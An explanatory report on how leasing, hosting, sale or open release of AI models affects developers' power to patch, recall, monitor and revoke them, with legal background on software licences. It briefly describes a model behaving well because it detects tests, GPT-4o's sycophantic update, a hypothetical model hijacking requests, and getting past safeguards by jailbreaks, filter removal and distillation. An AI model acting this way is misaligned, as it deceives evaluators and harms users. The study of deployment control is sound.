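# Leasing, Subscription, Sale or Open Release: Who Keeps Control of Deployed AI

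## Ways of supplying an AI system and the powers each leaves its developer

The developer of an AI system, meaning the organisation that trained the underlying model, can run the system on its own servers and charge for access. It can also lease out a device, license the model to a company that runs it on its own machines, sell a product with the model inside, or publish the model for anyone to download. These options differ in price, privacy and convenience, and in whether the developer can still repair a fault, withdraw the system, see how people use it, or end someone's access after release.

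The best models that are free to download are less than a year behind the best that developers do not release for download, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A customer who wants a capable system can therefore often choose between arrangements that leave the developer with almost complete control and ones that leave it with almost none.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

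A model consists mainly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can do this without the training data or the developer's help.

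The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model's size. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published for download, has 405 billion weights. They fill 810 gigabytes of memory at their original precision of two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes if reduced to one byte each. A single Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the one-byte version needs at least eight such chips and the two-byte version eleven. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 a chip, the smaller set cost at least $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. A medium-sized company could afford that, but most households could not. Renting chips from a cloud provider avoids the upfront cost. Small models need far less hardware, and an eight-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

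Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, but their weights can be copied like any other computer file. A thief who took the weights would get as much as if the developer had published them, and the developer would have had no chance to prepare as it can before a planned release. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

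Possession matters so much because whoever holds the model controls its safeguards. When a developer hosts a model, its server can filter each request, check the model's answer and keep a record. The developer can change any of these steps without asking the user. A user who runs the model on their own machine can skip them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters supplied with a downloadable model are trivial for its holder to switch off. Training also builds a tendency to refuse harmful requests into the weights themselves, but fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can undo it. The weights file itself does not send data to the developer or fetch updates.

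Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication of the weights as the critical point, because a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down only until then. This distinction works well for the two ends of the range, but it overlooks several arrangements in which the customer holds a machine, and perhaps the weights on it, under conditions.

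### Six arrangements

Under a hosted subscription, the customer pays for continuing access while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The customer may use a chat application or an API, which lets the customer's own programs send requests to the model. Service ends when payment or permission ends.

A leased device stays in the customer's home or workplace for a term, after which it must be returned or stop working. For example, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a humanoid household robot from the company 1X, with a built-in language model, priced at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month. Customers who pay monthly do so until they return the robot and never come to own it, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*.

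On-premises deployment means that a customer runs a closed model, one whose weights the developer has not published, under licence on machines in the customer's own building. Google supplies its Gemini models this way. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini in 2025 as the first top-capability closed model offered for customers' premises, including sites with no link to outside networks; Anthropic and OpenAI did not then supply their latest models on those terms. A customer can hold the machine without being able to read the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes hardware that Google manages on the customer's network and that protects the weights in two ways. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while the machine works on it, and remote attestation lets a distant party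 check what software the machine is running. Dell, which supplies servers for the system, states that models stay encrypted all the way to the memory of the graphics chips.

When an AI system is sold inside a connected product, the buyer owns the product permanently, but it stays linked to its maker. The $20,000 version of the 1X robot is an example, since it has Wi-Fi and 5G and 1X promises new abilities with every software update. The model may run in the product or on a remote server. Often the product's maker did not train the model and has a hosted subscription with the company that did, so a single toy or appliance involves both a sale and a subscription.

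In a sale without a connection, the model runs entirely inside the product, which has no network link or works fully without one. The buyer gets a version that nobody can change remotely.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Most developers keep back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences, although people often call these models open source. Users can run the model themselves, modify it, pass it on, or become suppliers by offering it as a hosted service.

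### Four powers

Patching a system means changing it after deployment to fix a fault. A patch may change the model's weights through further training, or it may change the filters and standing instructions around them, which is quicker and leaves the underlying model unchanged. A recall is action to correct a product that has already reached its users or to take it out of use, though EU statutes have their own definitions. A patch can therefore serve as a recall when new software fixes the fault, but a recall involves no patch when the only remedy is to withdraw the product.

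Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company could publish a better version and ask sites to take the old one down, but neither step would affect the copies people already have.

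Monitoring is the developer's ability to see how people use its system and what the system does. It covers individual requests, if someone keeps records of them, and patterns such as one customer sending thousands of similar questions. Revocation ends a user's ability to use the system, or only the legal right to use it, in which case the user may still be able to run it.

### Technical access, contract and law

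Each power can rest on technical access, contract or law. A developer has technical access when it can act on the machine, for instance by replacing a file on a server or refusing a login. Under a contract, the customer makes the developer a promise, which a court may enforce if the developer learns of a breach and thinks a lawsuit is worth the cost. Law imposes duties and limits regardless of what the parties have agreed. For example, a regulator may require a manufacturer to correct a dangerous product, and consumer law may forbid a seller to disable goods that a customer has paid for.

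Under its licence for Llama 3.2, Meta relies on contract alone to control copies of the model. Meta may terminate the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta has no access to the machine that holds the copy, so it depends on the user to delete it.

Even when a model is hosted, its developer may lack technical access, because another company may run the servers. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other developers' models. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the service's documentation, explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor customers' prompts and answers. For Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock, from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps prompts and answers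 for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them. Anthropic requires human review in return for access, but it cannot carry out the review itself because AWS does not share the content with it. These terms have changed within the year. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, written at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reported that customers then had to consent to sharing their data with Anthropic.

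A developer can also have technical access without a clear right to use it. A company that can lock a robot over the internet keeps that ability after selling the robot outright. Whether it may lock the robot depends on the terms of sale, consumer law, and whether the software inside counts as sold or only licensed under the tests courts apply. A manufacturer with no technical access can still have a legal duty, which it must then carry out through letters, shop notices and refunds.

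A developer that can cut off access to its model may still have little control over a product that uses it, as an episode in November 2025 showed. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, discussed sex in detail and told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. The bear ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), and FoloToy paused sales of all its products. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear was back on sale later that month with a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism then found newer OpenAI models among the choices in the toy's web portal, though neither OpenAI nor FoloToy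 would say whether OpenAI had formally restored access. Futurism also noted that some of the advice about knives and matches had come in tests with a model from Mistral, which OpenAI's suspension could not have affected.

OpenAI was able to stop serving FoloToy at once, and it did so, but it could not take back bears already sold or prevent the toymaker from buying another company's model. OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors the developers who use its API and enforces its rules on them, but an outside group's testing, not OpenAI's monitoring, exposed the problem with the bear.

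The table shows which powers each arrangement leaves the developer. It assumes that the developer makes any device involved and runs its own servers. If a partner such as AWS runs the servers, the developer must ask the partner to act, and the entries in the first row become contractual.

| Arrangement | Patch | Recall | Monitor | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted subscription | Technical | Technical | Technical | Technical |
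| Leased device | Technical while the device connects | Technical for software while the device connects; only contractual for its return | Technical while the device connects | Technical if the device has a remote lock; otherwise only contractual |
| On-premises licence | Only contractual, unless the developer manages the hardware | Only contractual, unless the developer manages the hardware | Only contractual, unless the developer manages the hardware | Only contractual, unless the software needs a key that the developer renews |
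| Sale inside a connected product | Technical while the product connects | Technical for software while the product connects; absent for the object itself | Technical while the product connects | Technical for functions that need the maker's servers, or if there is a remote lock |
| Sale without a connection | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only contractual, if a licence covers the software |
| Open-weight release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only contractual, if the licence allows termination |

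The rows for a leased device and a connected sale are nearly identical. The engineering can be identical too, as with the two ways of paying for the 1X robot. Under a lease, however, the company keeps ownership and can demand the machine back. In the bottom two rows, the supplier may still have a legal duty to warn or refund owners, but it has no direct means of changing what the system does.

### An invented example: a household robot gives dangerous advice

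Suppose a company trains a model for household robots. An owner asks their robot how to clear a blocked drain, and it recommends mixing two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when combined. The owner falls ill, recovers, and calls the company.

Suppose first that the robots are on a hosted subscription and send every question to the company's servers. On the first day, engineers search the records for similar answers and add a filter that blocks advice on mixing chemicals, which takes effect by each robot's next question. Within a month, the company has retrained and tested the model and written to the households that received the same advice. A year later, the faulty version is no longer running anywhere, unless someone stole a copy. However, the robots will also stop answering if the company closes its servers.

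If the company leases out robots that carry the model on board, it sends an update on the first day, but robots that are switched off or offline miss it. The company has a current address and a monthly payment for each robot, so by the end of the month it can list those that missed the update and require customers to reconnect or return them. After a year, the only robots still giving the old advice belong to a handful of customers who, in breach of contract, have stopped paying, kept the robot and left it offline.

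A chain of care homes holds an on-premises licence and runs the model on its own server for forty robots. The developer can only send the patch and telephone the chain's technical staff, who may switch the model off that afternoon or decide to wait. A month later, they could still be testing the new version, perhaps because it handles medication reminders differently. The contract may set a deadline for installing safety fixes. If it does not, the developer's best opportunity to press for installation comes when the licence is up for renewal, which may be most of a year away. If the developer had managed the server itself, the first day would have been much more like the first day under the hosted subscription.

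Owners who bought a connected robot get the same update on the same day as lessees, but within a month the company finds that some owners have turned updates off and others have resold their robots to people it doesn't know. It can offer a refund but cannot require owners to return their robots. By the end of the year, much depends on whether the company still maintains that model, because any robots still uncorrected when it stops issuing updates will stay that way.

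If the robots are unconnected, the company stops selling them and publishes a warning on the first day, but the robots already in homes don't change. During the month, it writes to registered buyers and offers a memory card with new software or a repair at a workshop. Some owners respond, but a year later an unknown number of robots still recommend the mixture, including some that were sold second-hand. Their owners also still have the machine they paid for, and no company can alter it or switch it off.

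If the company published the weights, it probably has no records to search and relies on outside reports to learn how widespread the fault is. It posts a corrected version on the first day and takes down the old one. Over the month, the firms that built robots on the model decide for themselves whether to switch. A firm that hosts the model on its own servers can correct its whole fleet in an afternoon, because whoever runs a copy now has the powers the developer gave up. Independent researchers can also examine the weights, and may find the cause or a better remedy before the company does. After a year, the original file is still in circulation, and nobody can count the altered versions that have the same fault under other names.

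### Three positions

Some writers recommend keeping powerful models on servers the developer controls. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers of the most capable models to keep control of access and to reserve the contractual right to restrict or withdraw a model after release. They exclude open models because these restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

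A rival position is that people who buy an AI system own it and may keep, repair, alter or resell it without the maker's permission. Its appeal is partly practical. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a model on local hardware stays available in the same version with no outside dependency, whereas a model behind an API can change without notice.

Advocates of open release go further and would give everyone the weights. Published weights let people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to a minority language or a medical practice, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and look for flaws the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues describe these benefits alongside the dangers. Advocates would judge the danger of a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects that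 open-weight models "come with no undo button".

The positions differ on four questions, most of them factual. The first is whether corrections reach the people who use a product, since a developer's power to issue patches does little good if the patches aren't installed. The second is whether a developer can keep control after handing the system over, through encryption on a customer's premises or safeguards that are hard to remove from published weights. The third is whether developers will abuse their control. The case for ownership rests largely on the suspicion that they will, because a company that can switch off a dangerous robot can also switch off one whose owner has merely displeased it. The fourth is who must answer for harm when the developer, the maker of the product and the owner could each have prevented part of it.

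## The case for keeping the model on the developer's servers

Developers discover some faults in a model only after many people have begun to use it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that testers cannot try every use, that some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other software or a determined attacker, and that a model may behave well in a test because it has detected the test. People also find ways to make a model more capable after release, such as by connecting it to other programs. If such faults are likely, somebody must be able to correct the model later, and a developer that has kept the weights can do this most easily.

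### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops the theory behind this position. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model's abilities through a channel it controls, and withholds whatever they would need to copy or alter the model. The weights are information that people can inspect and share, but on a suitable computer they are also a tool for tasks such as writing essays or sorting posts. A developer that publishes the weights hands over both, while one that hosts the model lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

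Shevlane argues that a developer cannot publish just enough information to allow only the good uses of a model, because people cannot use the model at all until they know enough to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft once tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest could not use it. Microsoft also could not take the information back or stop its recipients from sharing it.

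Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and how much. A developer can build them into the model through training or into the process for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illness can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. Hosting provides most of these controls automatically, because users never have the model file and so cannot alter it.

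Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see the requests and block customers who broke them. Shevlane thinks encrypted weights or expiring licence keys could give a developer some of the same control over software on a customer's machine, but calls this "an uphill struggle". Some products, such as self-driving cars, cannot depend on a constant internet connection, so at least part of their software has to run on board.

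Structured access also lets a company decide who may use an important technology while profiting from its sale. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, just as governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Publishing the weights would let each person use a model but give them no say in how others use it. The least powerful people would not necessarily gain the most either, since an employee who downloads workplace surveillance software still cannot install it on the boss's computer. Shevlane's answer depends on how good the outside rules are, and a company that hosts a model without such rules keeps the power that critics object to.

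### The deployment corrections toolkit

O'Brien and colleagues turned the general idea into a plan for emergencies. They advise developers to keep control of access, and every measure they propose depends on that control. They call these measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups.

- User restrictions block particular people or groups. In a wider emergency, the developer can instead cut off everyone except approved customers. By 2023 OpenAI had already blocked access from Italy and from particular internet addresses. Its suspension of the toymaker FoloToy was another restriction of this type.
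- Frequency limits cap how many prompts users may send in an hour, how many calls the model may make to other programs, or how many applications may run on it. They suit harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation.
- Capability or feature limits shorten the text a model can take into account, filter its answers, stop customers from fine-tuning it, or prevent it from carrying out tasks by itself. The developer can also retrain the model to avoid a dangerous subject, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.
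- Use-case limits ban high-stakes applications, replace a general model with narrower ones, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. A ban on certain applications works only if the developer knows who its customers are and what they are doing.
- Shutdown ranges from withdrawing a model from sale to cutting the power to its servers or destroying the weights. A developer may also promise not to restore the model until independent reviewers approve.

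These measures can be used together. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, making it practical for the first time to run the model as an agent that does long tasks alone. Journalists then find that agents built on the model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the culprits before it lifts the limit again. Most customers still have a slower service during this time, whereas a shutdown would have cut them off.

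Much of the paper is about preparation. The developer should decide in advance which events trigger a correction and who may order one, and should agree with hospitals or power companies on what they will use if the model goes down. In another invented case, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep.

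A developer may still hesitate to use these powers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either. A company that withdraws an established model breaks its customers' products and may lose those customers to a less cautious rival. It suffers the same losses if the alarm proves false. Hosting does not remove this pressure to keep a model available, but O'Brien and colleagues hope that regulation and agreements between companies will reduce it.

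### How a developer patches a hosted model

When a user sends a request to a hosted model, the server adds the developer's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to the user's text. A filter then checks the request before the server sends it to the model, and another filter may check the answer before the user sees it.

The quickest patch is to change the standing instructions. These are ordinary text, so a new version can apply from the next request without any training. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced an August 2026 example in which Anthropic used such instructions to tell its Claude models about events after their training. Instructions can also reduce bad behaviour, but a model may not always follow them.

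A filter takes longer to change. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise a type of request or answer. When somebody finds a way past it, the developer collects examples of the new method, retrains the classifier and tests whether it now detects them. A stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests too. Routing reduces this problem, because the server can send a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of blocking it.

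To change the model itself, engineers load a different file of weights onto the servers and direct users' requests to it. Going back to an earlier version is relatively quick because the file already exists and people have used it for months, whereas a corrected version needs new training and tests.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends using the fastest methods first. Within an hour, the developer should restrict access or block the inputs known to cause harm. Over the first day it should extend the block to similar inputs, and over the following days or weeks it should correct the classifier or the model. Microsoft also advises observing the system for a period after each stage, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and one good answer does not prove that the fix works.

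OpenAI used two of these methods to undo the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Besides flattering users, the new version fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, user reports and the company's own checks had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the standing instructions late that night, which removed much of the harm, and began restoring the previous weights on Monday. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

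ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice of the reversal. The company corrected the product for all of them within about five days of the first release, and none of them had to install anything.

The same episode shows a weakness in relying on later correction. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the results of automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good. It had no test for sycophancy. It now thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the model more flattering. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may lead developers to play down risks before release and rely too much on fixing them afterwards. Being able to roll a model back easily may well make this more likely.

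OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same model name. With a moving name like this, every user gets both repairs and new faults. A pinned version's name always refers to the same weights, so a business can test its product once and expect the model to stay the same. Users of a pinned version avoid bad updates, but they keep any fault in the old weights until they switch or the developer retires that version. The developer can still change the filters around a pinned model, so it gives up only part of its power to patch.

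### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic used hosting to release a model in stages. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic wanted them all to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

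Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also reported that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. The restriction therefore gave the defenders a limited head start, which helped them only to the extent that they wrote and installed repairs in time.

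On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on the answers. The server sends flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. At launch Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that the classifiers also flagged harmless questions. Approved security organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions on cybersecurity. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have limited the less restricted version to those organisations.

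In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends the inconvenience by arguing that the realistic alternative was Opus for every request. That seems right for most users, though biologists lost more than others because most of their requests went to the weaker model. The timing is less reassuring, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and a week later it judged its own strong enough. Outside testers had examined those safeguards, but Anthropic made the decision.

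Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for all customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not suspend only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The toolkit's user restrictions depend on knowing who the users are, and a developer that lacks this information may have to cut off far more people than necessary.

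Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic disputed the need for the suspension because its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. Whether or not the suspension was needed, the company withdrew a widely used model within hours and restored it with the new classifier 19 days later.

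### The argument from irreversibility

A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but it cannot get the copies back once it has published them. This is a reason to try the model out on the developer's servers first, provided that the developer is likely to learn something from the trial and the drawbacks are not too great.

Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and q the chance that a hosted trial finds the flaw if it exists. Let H be the harm avoided by finding it before publication, and d the cost of delay, measured in the same units as H. The trial finds a serious flaw with probability p × q, so its expected benefit is pqH. Waiting is the better choice when

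pqH > d.

Suppose that p is 0.05, q is 0.5 and d is 20. The trial then has a one in forty chance of finding a serious flaw. If H is 1,000, the expected benefit is 25 and the developer should wait. If H is 600, the benefit is only 15 and the developer should publish at once. The two choices are equally good when H is 800.

This calculation assumes the trial does no harm, which was not true of GPT-4o's flattering update. If a flawed model does harm h while the developer is hosting it, the expected benefit falls by p × h. In the example with H at 1,000, waiting beats publishing by only 5 units, and that margin disappears once h reaches 100, a tenth of the harm the trial is meant to prevent. A developer can keep h low by admitting only a few trusted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a small group may miss faults that the public would find.

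The value of q depends on the type of flaw. Two days of ordinary use exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but a hosted trial is much less likely to expose dangers that arise when people alter a model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the results of a safety test on the original weights do not carry over to copies that others have fine-tuned, merged with other models or connected to tools. A developer that plans to publish the model would have to make such alterations itself during the trial to learn much about their dangers.

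H must exclude any harm that would happen anyway. If a rival is about to publish a similar model that would cause half of the 1,000 units of harm, H is 500 and the expected benefit falls to 12.5. The loss d includes whatever people could have done with the published weights in the meantime.

The formula supports a trial better than it supports hosting a model forever. If a trial finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A second, equally thorough trial would again cost 20 but have an expected benefit of only about 13, even with H at 1,000. On these numbers, the developer should run one trial and publish the model if it finds nothing.

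Supporters of permanent hosting need to show either that serious faults will keep appearing for years or that the danger comes from an ability that makes the model useful. Mythos Preview is an example of the second case, since both defenders and attackers can use its ability to find software flaws. Toh and Jain accept published weights for less capable systems, where a misused copy can do limited damage, but would keep the most capable ones on controlled servers for identified users.

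### Where hosted control leaks

Hosted filters can fail. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one, and aims to make the search so slow and expensive that the company can detect and stop an attack before it spreads. Even a quick response may come too late, because closing a user's account does not take back the answers already given. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has already received and circulated the design of a dangerous pathogen.

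Detecting attacks also requires keeping records of what people ask, because some attacks are spread over many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic says it will not train models on these records, logs each time staff read them, and deletes them after the 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring is now closely linked to possible government access. A law firm or hospital that cannot let an outside company store client or patient information may have to use a weaker model or run one itself.

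Theft of the weights would also end the developer's control, and companies that guard valuable models do make ordinary mistakes. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic accidentally revealed Mythos Preview two weeks before announcing it, when a badly configured publishing system exposed a draft blog post but no weights. A leak of one developer's model can also weaken another developer's defences. O'Brien and colleagues imagine users of a leaked model using it to devise attacks on a rival's hosted model faster than the rival can patch its filters, until the rival has to withdraw its model.

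A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The copier owns the resulting weights and can publish them, and the original developer cannot patch or recall them.

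Hosting offers some defence against distillation. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each user may send, although a copier could spread its questions over many accounts. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as attempted distillation, the server passes it to Opus 4.8, so the copier's model learns from the weaker system's answers. This works only if the classifiers recognise the attempt, and a copier has good reason to make its questions look like an ordinary customer's.

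## The case for selling AI as property, and the law of software licences

A developer that can correct a hosted model for every customer can also change a model a customer was happy with, raise its price, or withdraw it. People who favour sale think anyone who pays for a system and comes to depend on it should be able to keep it, inspect it, have anyone they choose repair it, and resell it. If OpenAI had sold copies of GPT-4o, a business running its own copy in April 2025 could have declined the update that made the model more flattering.

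The fullest versions of this argument concern older digital goods. In *The End of Ownership* (2016), the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz argue that companies use licence terms and software locks to deny buyers of digital goods the rights they would have over a paper book. Farmers make the same complaint about tractors that only the maker's dealers can fully repair. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, described farmers as "at the mercy of Deere's monopoly over repair tools", according to Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. A farmer who has to wait a week for an authorised technician to repair a tractor may miss the harvest.

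### What a seller gives up at the first sale

Copyright gives its holder the exclusive right to distribute copies of a work. Under the first-sale rule, which European lawyers call exhaustion, the holder loses that right over a particular copy once they have sold it. The US Supreme Court set out the rule in 1908, in a case about a publisher that had printed a notice in a book saying that any shop selling it for less than a dollar would infringe copyright. The court held that the publisher could control the first sale of each copy but not the price at which shops resold it. The rule covers only the copy sold, so a buyer may sell it or give it away but may not make more copies.

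Software complicates this, because a computer has to copy a program into memory to run it. US law lets the owner of a copy do this without permission, but someone who holds a copy under licence can do so only if the licence allows it. Running a model also means copying its weights into memory, so if copyright protects the weights, a hospital or factory that does not own its copy may need the developer's permission even to run the model.

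It also matters whether a forbidden resale breaks a contract or infringes copyright. A contract binds the parties who agreed to it, but a developer can bring a copyright claim against someone who bought the copy third-hand and never saw the terms. A developer that wants to control copies after they change hands therefore has good reason to insist that it never sold them.

### Vernor v. Autodesk

The leading American case on this point began with an office sale in 2007, when Timothy Vernor, an eBay seller, bought four used copies of AutoCAD Release 14, a design program made by Autodesk, from the firm Cardwell/Thomas & Associates. The firm had upgraded to a newer version for $495 a copy, compared with $3,750 for a new licence, and the upgrade terms required it to destroy the old copies. Vernor had never agreed to those terms. He apparently sold two copies for about $600 each before Autodesk's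 repeated complaints led eBay to suspend his account for a month.

Vernor asked a federal court to declare his sales lawful, and the trial judge did so, reasoning that Autodesk had sold the copies because it never required customers to give them back. The appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed. As Callahan wrote in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a software user is a licensee and not an owner where the copyright holder

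1. specifies that the user is granted a licence,
2. significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software, and
3. imposes notable restrictions on its use.

Autodesk's terms did all three. They also reserved title to every copy and banned use outside the Western Hemisphere. Cardwell/Thomas had therefore never owned its copies, so it could not make Vernor an owner, and his customers would infringe copyright by installing the program.

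Callahan treated the single payment and the right to keep the copy indefinitely as relevant, but not enough to make the deal a sale. The same court had earlier thought that a deal between Warner Brothers and the actress Vanessa Redgrave for a print of the film *Camelot* strongly resembled a sale. Redgrave could not resell or copy the print, but she had paid for it and did not have to return it.

The test is weak from a buyer's point of view because it relies entirely on licence terms that the supplier writes. After the ruling, *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advised copyright owners who wanted to restrict later distribution to draft licences that keep title to the copies. Callahan called the policy arguments on both sides serious and left them to Congress. Autodesk had argued that limits on resale let it charge students less, spread its costs over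 more buyers and pursue pirates. The American Library Association feared that book publishers and record labels would adopt the same terms, and that people selling a used computer would first have to delete its software.

### UsedSoft v. Oracle

European law took the opposite position two years later. Oracle licensed its database software in blocks of at least 25 users, so a company with 27 users had to take two blocks. The German company UsedSoft bought surplus licences from Oracle's customers and resold them, although the right to use the program was non-transferable under Oracle's terms.

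In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Oracle had sold copies of its software to customers, whatever the contract called the transaction. The Court treated the download and the licence as one transaction because a copy is useless without permission to run it. It classed that transaction as a sale because the customer paid a fee that reflected the economic value of the copy and could use the copy for an unlimited period. The Court reasoned that if the contract's wording decided the matter, suppliers could escape exhaustion by writing "licence" in place of "sale". Once Oracle had sold a copy in the EU, its ban on transfers could not stop the customer from reselling it.

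A reseller must make its own copy unusable when it sells, and it may not split a licence for a block of users and sell the part it doesn't need. The second limit excluded much of UsedSoft's own trade. The Court also held that patches supplied under a maintenance contract become part of the copy the customer bought. The customer may keep using the patched version after the contract lapses, and a later buyer gets that version too.

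Lawyers have disputed the reasoning. The Oslo Law Review article *Legally Flawed but Politically Sound?* (2014) calls the use of exhaustion online controversial, because the settled rule concerned physical copies such as books and discs. A lawyer told Out-Law News that developers could also avoid the ruling by no longer granting rights of unlimited duration. A developer that offers five years of use instead of perpetual use has, in effect, moved from sale to lease.

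### A perpetual licence for model weights

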